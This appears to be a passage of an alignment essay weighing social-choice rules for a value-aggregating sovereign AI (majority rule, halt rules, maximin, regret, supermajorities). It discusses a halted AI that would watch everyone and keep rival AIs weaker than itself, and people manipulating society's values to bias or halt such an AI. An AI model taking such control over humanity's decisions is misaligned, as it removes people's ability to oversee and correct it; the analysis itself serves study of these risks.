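A rule that measures gains and losses relative to halting can also protect the people who would lose most from a change while leaving those who are already worst off without help. Suppose that if the AI halts, a famine will leave each of the 51 people at −50 points, while the 49 have plenty of food and stay at 0. The majority's plan would end the famine and raise each of the 51 to +10, but it would lower each of the 49 to −1. The AI halts because the plan would make the 49 worse off than halting would. This improves the score on the proof's measure from −1 to 0, but the worst-off people end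 up at −50 instead of −1.

### When the smaller group would rather be overruled

Halting could also be dangerous for everyone. Suppose it leads with probability p to a catastrophe in which each person loses 500 points, and otherwise leaves everyone at 0. Its expected value to each person is −500p. In the severe case, each of the 49 loses 100 points under A, so they prefer A to halting if p exceeds 0.2. In the mild case, they prefer A if p exceeds 0.002.

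The table gives these thresholds for different losses under A. It also shows when A would have a higher total than halting.

| Loss to each of the 49 under A | They prefer A if the chance of catastrophe exceeds | A has the higher total if the chance exceeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2% | A is always higher |
| 10 | 2% | A is always higher |
| 100 | 20% | 8.8% |
| 500 | They never prefer A | 48% |
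| 1,000 | They never prefer A | 97% |

The proof can still hold if the AI takes this danger into account, but it protects people less. At p = 0.3, halting is worth −150 points to everyone. An AI that compared A with this figure would go ahead in the severe case, because the 49 would lose only 100 points each. It would allow any plan under which nobody lost more than 150 points. If the AI ignored the danger and treated halting as worth 0, it would halt. Each of the 49 would then expect to lose 150 points instead of the 100 they would lose under majority rule, so halting would be worse even for the people it was meant to protect.

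Yudkowsky was willing to be overruled himself. He wrote that it would be "better than being dead" if he turned out to be in a 5% minority whose philosophies led to pure libertarianism, and had already thrown away his one chance to free humanity.

That answer makes sense if being overruled is like the mild case or even the severe one. But Cederborg has argued in comments that an AI with a badly chosen goal could produce something far worse than extinction. If each person loses 500 points from extinction and each of the 49 people loses 1,000 under the majority's plan, the 49 would choose to halt even if extinction were certain to follow. So whether a minority should fear a halt depends on how likely the worst outcome of halting is and how that outcome compares with the minority's treatment under the majority's plan.

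### What might follow a halt

After an AI halts, the danger may come from other people who are building AIs less carefully. In 2004, Yudkowsky expected that most people who made foolish choices about an AI's goals would also get the engineering wrong and kill everyone. He thought there were plenty of such people and that faster computers steadily reduced the skill they needed.

The length of a halt therefore matters. Suppose each year without a working sovereign AI carries a 2% chance that somebody else's AI causes the catastrophe. The accumulated chance passes 0.2%, the threshold in the mild case, after about five weeks, and 20%, the threshold in the severe case, after more than eleven years. A short pause to fix a design would be worthwhile for a minority facing persecution, but even two months would be too long for a minority facing a nuisance.

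The same builders might try again with a different plan. Yudkowsky's fallback, if extrapolated volition did not work, was "Applied Theology", in which humanity would hand its destiny to a humane god built for the purpose. He thought this worse than leaving people in charge but better than death. It would also be odd for an AI to halt because it could not satisfy both groups, and for its successor then to decide the matter without depending on either group's wishes.

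The defender of consensus suggested that if the first AI halted, it need not stop people unhappy with its inactivity from building a rival AI. The critic thought this would make the first AI irrelevant, because the next powerful AI that did not favour inaction would take control and keep all others out. Suppose that AI served a small group and left everyone else 200 points worse off. In the severe case, the 49 would then prefer option A to halting if the chance of such an AI exceeded one half.

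The first AI could avoid this by preventing anyone from building a rival. According to the critic, it would then have to watch everything people did and keep other AIs weaker than itself. It would do little good itself and would stop people from building an AI that protected minorities, yet people could still kill one another by ordinary means. It would be strange to say this AI had halted, since it would control the most important decision humanity had left.

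A halt would be less dangerous if something else already kept rivals in check. As Cederborg notes in a comment, Arbital's entry on CEV assumes that people build a more limited AI first and a CEV-style sovereign later. If the limited AI could shut down unauthorised projects, people might have years to repair a sovereign AI that had halted.

They might not use those years well. Cederborg describes a world in which a limited AI blocks all rivals and a sovereign AI can start only if two thirds of a global electorate approve. A large majority likes one design, while a minority prefers another that differs in whom it counts at the start. Most people expect that counting animals would lead the AI to end animal suffering at the cost of destroying ecosystems, so the political argument is about that outcome. The minority is gaining supporters, and the majority could lose its two thirds at any time.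 If the majority's design has 70% support and loses one percentage point a year, it will fall below two thirds in a little over three years.

In Cederborg's story, both designs share a hidden flaw that leads to the same horrific outcome. Researchers are looking for such flaws, but adding more people speeds up their work only to a limited extent. As in his Security Council example, those in control may launch before the researchers finish. A halt would put people in the same position, and each side would know that its opponents might control the next attempt.

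### Provoking a halt on purpose

If conflict makes an AI stop, anyone who wants it to stop has a reason to create conflict. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) argues that many proposals for AI to follow society's combined values, including CEV, have overlooked the possibility that someone could manipulate those values to bias the AI. The paper uses red teaming, which means looking for a system's weaknesses as an attacker would.

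A halt rule could make this kind of manipulation much easier. In a population of eight billion split 51 to 49, someone who wanted to reverse a majority decision would have to change the minds of about 80 million people. If one objector is enough to trigger a halt, they would have to change only one person's mind. If the rule tolerated one objector per million, the number would rise to just over 8,000, which a determined movement could probably find.

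People could also turn themselves into sincere objectors. Suppose one of the 49 trains himself to hate living under an AI, so that both B and C leave him 1 point worse off than halting. If the AI halts instead of carrying out B, the other 99 people lose 843 points in total. If people could transfer points to each other, he could demand nearly all of those points in return for accepting B. A halt rule can therefore let a person gain power by becoming easy to harm, whereas Bill, in Cederborg's objection to the moral parliament, gains power by wanting to harm other people.

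Extrapolation might undo the training, just as it removes Fred's hatred of Steve. But Fred wants to be rid of his hatred, while the objector might be glad of his because it benefits him so much. A better-informed version of the objector might keep it for the same reason.

Some people would trigger a halt without changing themselves. Suppose the leaders of a rival project belong to the larger group and think there is a 60% chance that their own AI would come next if this one halted. They value that outcome at 20 points and otherwise expect 0, so halting is worth 12 points to them, while B is worth only 9. The AI would therefore halt, even though B would have been better for everyone than the original baseline of 0. Designers could have the AI ignore what people hope to gain from a later AI, but some of the 49 might have equally strong reasons to hope for a later AI that treated them better,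 and the AI would have to ignore those hopes too.

A halt rule also affects how hard people fight over an AI before anyone starts it. One of Yudkowsky's aims in 2004 was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over an AI's starting design. The defender of consensus claimed that opponents could safely support a consensus AI, because it would do only what they agreed with and otherwise leave them alone. This argument is strong in the severe case, where each of the 49 would gain 100 points from replacing majority rule with the halt rule, and each of the 51 would gain only 10 from the opposite change. In the mild case, each of the 49 would gain only 1 point and each of the 51 would still gain 10, so the halt rule would give people a stronger motive to fight than majority rule would.

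In any case, the critic was not reassured. Nobody could know beforehand what the AI would find people agreed on, and an AI that kept all other AIs weak would prevent the critic from ever building one that did more. The critic would rather stop the project by force than let it finish first.

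## Choosing between rules when each is better in some cases

Suppose designers must choose between majority rule and a halt rule that stops the AI whenever the majority's favourite would leave anyone worse off than halting. In the running example, the halt rule stops the AI in both the mild and the severe case. Majority rule gives higher total welfare than halting in the mild case and much lower total welfare in the severe case, so designers who must choose before they know which case the AI will face need a way to weigh the two.

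### Expected total, worst outcome and regret

The expected total is the average of the possible totals, weighted by how likely each one is. If the severe case has probability p, the expected total under majority rule is

−4,390p + 461(1 − p) = 461 − 4,851p

Halting always gives 0. Majority rule is therefore better only if p is below 461/4,851, or about 9.5%.

This method requires designers to estimate how often a majority would want something terrible after an extrapolation that nobody has carried out. The answer also depends heavily on how bad the severe case is. If each of the 49 lost 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.9%, and at 10,000 points it would fall below 0.1%. Designers would then have to distinguish a one-in-500 chance from a one-in-2,000 chance. The method also assumes that gains to some people can make up for losses to others.

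Another method, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the rule whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst total under majority rule is −4,390, and the worst result for any one person is −100. Halting gives 0 on both measures, so it is the better choice under maximin, which requires no estimate of probabilities.

The problem with maximin is that it gives a tiny risk as much weight as a large one. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she must fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she should stay in New York, however safe the flight is and however much she wants the job. Designers following maximin would also choose the halt rule if the severe case had a one-in-a-million chance, at an almost certain loss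 of 461 points.

Maximin can also favour majority rule. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that halting leads to a catastrophe in which everyone loses 500 points, and that this cannot happen if the AI acts. The worst result of halting is then −500 for each person, compared with −100 for the 49 under majority rule.

A third method uses regret, the gap between the result of the chosen rule and the best result that any available rule would have given in the same case. Under majority rule, the regret is 4,390 in the severe case and 0 in the mild one. Under the halt rule, it is 0 in the severe case and 461 in the mild one. Designers who want to minimize their largest possible regret will choose the halt rule, because its largest regret is 461, compared with 4,390 for majority rule.

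Minimax regret accounts for missed benefits, which maximin ignores, and it needs no probabilities. But under minimax regret, the choice between two rules can change if the designers add a third, reckless rule that nobody would choose.

| Rule | Total, severe case | Total, mild case | Largest regret with two rules | Largest regret with three rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority rule | −4,390 | +461 | 4,390 | 4,539 |
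| Halt rule | 0 | 0 | 461 | 5,000 |
| Reckless rule | −10,000 | +5,000 | – | 10,000 |

The reckless rule has the largest regret, so the designers reject it. But because it does so well in the mild case, the regret from halting there rises to 5,000. The method now selects majority rule, although neither majority rule nor the halt rule has changed.

Designers can avoid this problem if they can write a rule that leads to option B in both cases. Option B's total is 851 in each, so such a rule beats majority rule and the halt rule on expected total, worst outcome and regret.

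### Choosing without knowing one's group

The 51 have an interest in majority rule, and the 49 in halting. Harsanyi and Rawls tried to remove this kind of bias by asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would be.

Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being each member of the population and maximises expected utility. Option A is worth 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × (−100) = −43.9 in the severe case and 4.61 in the mild case. These figures are the totals divided by 100, so the chooser switches from majority rule to halting at the same 9.5% threshold. This argument is separate from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, though both lead to adding up utilities.

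The chooser has to imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. In Harsanyi's example, someone judging whether a fish-rich diet is fair to students in a dormitory should consider how much the students like fish, regardless of whether he likes it himself. Harsanyi thinks we can make such comparisons because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone, so anyone with another person's biology and life history would have that person's preferences. People know too little about one another to do this without error, but an AI that could extrapolate everyone's preferences might know enough. In the severe case, however, a chooser who imagines being one of the 51 must also take on any wish to persecute the others and count the satisfaction of fulfilling it.

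In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls puts people behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their social position, their talents or their values. They choose the basic principles of their society by maximin, which judges each arrangement by how it treats whoever is worst off. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and he measured people's positions by their share of things such as rights, opportunities and income, so applying his reasoning to points in a table takes it beyond its original use. If we apply it anyway, halting beats A in both cases, because the 49 always lose something under A.

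When the AI can choose B, the two approaches agree, because B has both the highest average, 8.51, and the best result for whoever is worst off, 8. Harsanyi thought that his theory and Rawls's would usually have similar practical consequences. But if A and halting are the only options in the mild case, Harsanyi's chooser takes A, while Rawls's chooser halts to spare each of the 49 the loss of one point.

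Rawls and Harsanyi differ partly over probabilities. Rawls thinks people behind the veil have no basis for saying how likely they are to be one person or another. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid making such judgements. Suppose you must choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if she loses. If you choose the first, you act as if her chance of winning is at least one half, and if you choose the second, as if it is at most one half. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that.

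But the difficulty of estimating probabilities plays only a minor role in Rawls's argument for maximin, as he later said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions under which he thought maximin was rational. People must have little or no basis for estimating probabilities. The choice maximin recommends must guarantee them something acceptable, so that they care relatively little about gaining more. And the alternatives must include outcomes they could not accept.

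The same entry illustrates the point with a lottery. One ticket pays either 0 or 100, and the other pays either 0.01 or 1. Maximin recommends the second ticket. That choice is normally absurd, but it is sensible if you need 0.01 to save your life.

Rawls's conditions for using maximin fit the severe case much better than the mild one. Few people could accept persecution by a superintelligence, and launching a sovereign AI may be as irrevocable as the choice behind the veil of ignorance. But people can live with losing one point, so his conditions give little support to halting over a nuisance. They also give little support to halting during a famine, because the outcome that halting guarantees is then unacceptable.

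Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two men disagreed more about morality than about decision theory. Harsanyi gives his chooser an equal chance of being anyone, which expresses an ideal of impersonality and allows him to combine everyone's utilities into one figure. Rawls wanted his chooser to represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. If Moehler is right, a better theory of rational choice would not tell designers which chooser to follow.

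Designers could also take a position between the two. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a view that gives extra weight to people in worse positions without ignoring everybody else. In one version, the chooser starts from the worst possible result and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. With a probability p of the severe case, majority rule is then worth

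−100 + 99(1 − 0.49p)² + 11(0.51)²

This falls below 0 once p exceeds about 1.9%, so the chooser switches to halting at a much lower p than Harsanyi's chooser does. Buchak's view also relies on a version of the equal-chance assumption, which *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* rejects as untenable.

### The costs of being overruled and of failing to decide

Majority rule and the halt rule differ in how many people must accept an option before the AI carries it out. Majority rule requires 51 of the 100, and the halt rule requires all 100 to find the option at least as good as halting. Designers could choose a number in between.

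The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyse this choice in *The Calculus of Consent*, mainly in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They ask which rule a self-interested person would want before knowing which decisions will come up. That person faces two costs.

One is the cost of being overruled, which they call external cost. It is highest when any single person can decide for the whole group. If anyone could order repairs to their own street at everybody's expense, the town would spend far too much on roads. The cost falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero when everyone must agree, because each person can then block anything that would harm them.

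The other is the cost of reaching a decision. It rises with the number of people who must agree, very steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs only some of the group, its supporters can turn to someone else when one person asks for too much, but if it needs everybody, each person can hold out for the entire benefit. Buchanan and Tullock also include in this cost the value of deals that people fail to make. An AI might finish negotiating in moments, but these missed deals would remain. For example, if one holdout blocked option B, the group would forgo 851 points.

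The best rule is the one with the lowest combined cost. Suppose k of 100 people must agree, the expected cost of being overruled is h(100 − k), and the cost of deciding is 400/(101 − k). Here h represents how much harm the group's decisions can do. These formulas are invented, but they have the shapes that Buchanan and Tullock describe.

| Harm that decisions can do | Cost if 51 must agree | Cost if 81 must agree | Cost if 96 must agree | Cost if all must agree |
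|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slight (h = 0.25) | 20 | 25 | 81 | 400 |
| Moderate (h = 1) | 57 | 39 | 84 | 400 |
| Grave (h = 16) | 792 | 324 | 144 | 400 |

When the possible harm is slight or moderate, majority rule is far better than unanimity. When the harm is grave, unanimity is better than majority rule, but a requirement of 96 is better than either. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that people should use different rules for different matters, with near-unanimity for decisions that could take away someone's basic rights or property. They mention zoning boards that need nearly all the neighbours' consent before allowing a new use for a piece of land.

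They find no reason to think that 51% is generally a better requirement than any other. But two opposed groups cannot both meet it, which is an advantage over any requirement below half. An AI that acted on the wishes of any 40% of people could receive two incompatible instructions.

The model assumes that people expect to be on the winning side of some decisions and the losing side of others. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance to a society where classes, religious groups or ethnic groups form predictable coalitions and one coalition already has a clear advantage. The 51 are never overruled, so they would choose the lowest requirement that lets them win, while the 49 would want one that the 51 could not meet on their own.

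### When majority rule is best for everyone

The Rae–Taylor theorem rests on a similar assumption. Under this theorem, majority rule is best for everyone if people are equally likely to take either side and have equal stakes. The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed this result, and *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proved it for people who take sides independently of one another.

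With three people, you get your way under majority rule unless both of the others disagree with you. The chance of that is one in four, so you get your way 75% of the time. If a proposal needs unanimous support, you always get your way when you oppose it but only a quarter of the time when you favour it, for an average of 62.5%. If one of the three is a dictator, the dictator always gets their way and the other two do half the time, so the average is about 67%.

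The advantage of majority rule over unanimity shrinks in larger groups. Among 101 people, you would get your way about 54% of the time under majority rule and about 50% under unanimity. Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, adds that when the number of voters is odd, only majority rule gives them the highest average chance of getting their way. When the number is even, other rules can match majority rule, because half the voters get their way however a tie is broken.

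A solid majority breaks the symmetry that the theorem assumes. On questions that divide the two groups in the running example, the 51 always get their way and the 49 never do, so the theorem gives the 49 no reason to accept majority rule.

A person behind a veil of ignorance could restore some of the symmetry by assuming a 51% chance of belonging to the larger group. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, note that majority rule remains best from this point of view even if people's preferences are linked, as long as everyone has the same amount at stake. It can stop being best if the minority cares more than the majority. A rule that tosses a coin unless the majority is large enough can then be better for everyone before they know which side they will be on. In the severe case, a coin toss between A and halting is worth −21.95 to Harsanyi's chooser, half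 as bad as majority rule.

### Where to set a supermajority requirement

If everyone has a known amount at stake, designers can calculate how many supporters a plan should need. Suppose each supporter gains g and each opponent loses l. In a population of 100, the plan raises the total only if the number of supporters is greater than

100 × l/(g + l)

Option A therefore needs at least 91 supporters in the severe case but only 10 in the mild case, so no fixed requirement suits both. Schmitz and Tröger report a general version of this finding from the work that followed Rae's, which is that any supermajority requirement might be the best one when the stakes on the two sides differ.

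Any fixed requirement short of unanimity also leaves some minority unprotected, so a more promising approach is to vary the requirement by subject, as Buchanan and Tullock do. Designers could require near-unanimity for anything done to a person's body or mind, and much less agreement for the location of a power station. They would still have to decide which category each decision belongs in, and a single plan might contain both kinds.

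Experience with elections is a poor guide to how large a majority an AI should require. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* studies large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes some effort. People with more at stake are more likely to vote, so majority rule selects the option with the higher total welfare. A two-thirds requirement in such an election gives opponents' preferences four times as much weight as supporters'. An AI that counted everyone's extrapolated preferences would lose the information that turnout provides. Under a two-thirds requirement, it would count each opponent only twice as much as each supporter, however much the opponents cared.

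### When the advantages cannot be compared

Most of these calculations assume that somebody can say how much the losses of the 49 matter compared with the gains of the 51. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good. Improving one option slightly tests whether they are equal. Suppose a designer cannot say whether cheap electricity for the 51 is worth a hum that disturbs the 49. If the two considerations were exactly equal, making the electricity a little cheaper would settle the matter, so a designer who still cannot decide was not weighing equal considerations.

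The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that even if people always end up choosing something, this shows they had a preference only if a preference is nothing more than a disposition to choose. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, a person can choose without having one.

Ruth Chang thinks that options like these may still be comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. It may be impossible to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. So very different considerations can be easy to compare when one is much weightier. The severe case seems easy for this reason, since persecution by a superintelligence is far more serious than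 a small benefit to each of the 51. The mild case and many cases between the two might be hard.

Raz holds that reason permits a person in this position to choose either option. Chang adds that people can sometimes create new reasons for an option by committing themselves to it. These answers suit someone choosing between two careers, but they are less satisfactory when designers choose for other people. One of the 49 could ask why the designers' commitments should determine how much noise she has to live with. A coin toss would at least avoid favouring either side.

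Some choices would still be mistakes. B is better than halting for every person, so designers who could have B should not halt, even if they cannot compare A with either. They should also avoid switching back and forth. Suppose a second version of A gives each of the 51 an extra point, and designers cannot compare either version with halting. They could switch from the better version to halting, and then from halting to the original A. Neither step would look like a mistake, but each of the 51 would end up with one point less.

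### Disagreement about how to settle disagreement

People who disagree about what an AI should do may also disagree about which of these methods to use. They could vote on the method, but they would need a rule for that vote, another to choose that rule, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock recognise this infinite regress and set it aside by assuming that people adopt their first rules unanimously.

Schmitz and Tröger describe an attempt by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson to find rules that are "self-stable". A voting rule is self-stable if no other rule has enough support to replace it under the rule itself. In the running example, every requirement from 51 votes to 100 is self-stable. If the AI needs 51 votes to act, the 49 have too few votes to change that. If it needs 52 or more, the 51 cannot lower the requirement without votes from the 49. Whichever of these rules came first would remain,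 so designers cannot use self-stability to choose among them.

Designers also cannot ask what the group as a whole would prefer, because in Cederborg's view it has no will until somebody has fixed a rule. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he therefore denies that choosing a rule is a technical problem that designers could hand to a wise adviser or an obedient AI. Different advisers could choose different rules without any of them being wrong about what humanity wants.

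Yudkowsky hoped that people could agree on a procedure before anyone knew its results. Arbital's entry on CEV argues that Alice cannot easily persuade Carol that an AI should follow Alice's extrapolated volition instead of Bob's, because Carol has no reason to agree unless she expects Alice's to be closer to her own. It would be simpler for them all to agree to count everyone now alive. A commenter replies that people could argue just as well for counting everyone who has ever lived, for including future generations or for giving more weight to those who already have more influence. The commenter doubts that any of these proposals stands out enough for everyone to settle on it.

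People can still rule out some procedures without first agreeing on how to choose among the rest. The table shows the outcome of each of five rules in the severe case.

| Rule | Each of the 51 gets | Each of the 49 gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Follow the majority (A) | 10 | −100 |
| Halt if the majority's favourite harms anyone | 0 | 0 |
| Follow one randomly chosen person (A or C) | 6.08 | −46.1 |
| Exclude harmful options, then follow the majority (B) | 9 | 8 |
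| Exclude harmful options, then follow the minority (C) | 2 | 10 |

All 100 people would do better under the rule that leads to B than under the halt rule or the random choice. Each of them can see this without consulting the others, so they can reject those two before deciding how to combine their opinions. Similarly, Cederborg and Yudkowsky both reject the random-dictator baseline for CEV without having agreed on a replacement.

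In a population of billions, a few people would probably object to discarding any rule. Those who want to hurt others might like the random dictator because it gives them so much bargaining power. Designers would then have to decide how many dissenters they may overrule, which is itself a rule people could disagree on. The choice of threshold matters little if 99.9% of people reject a procedure, since it would be discarded under a simple majority, a two-thirds requirement or a 99% requirement. But it matters a great deal for the three rules left in the table, because the 51 prefer the rule that leads to A over the rule that leads to B, and the 49 prefer the reverse. The first rule would win under a simple majority, and neither would win under a two-thirds requirement.
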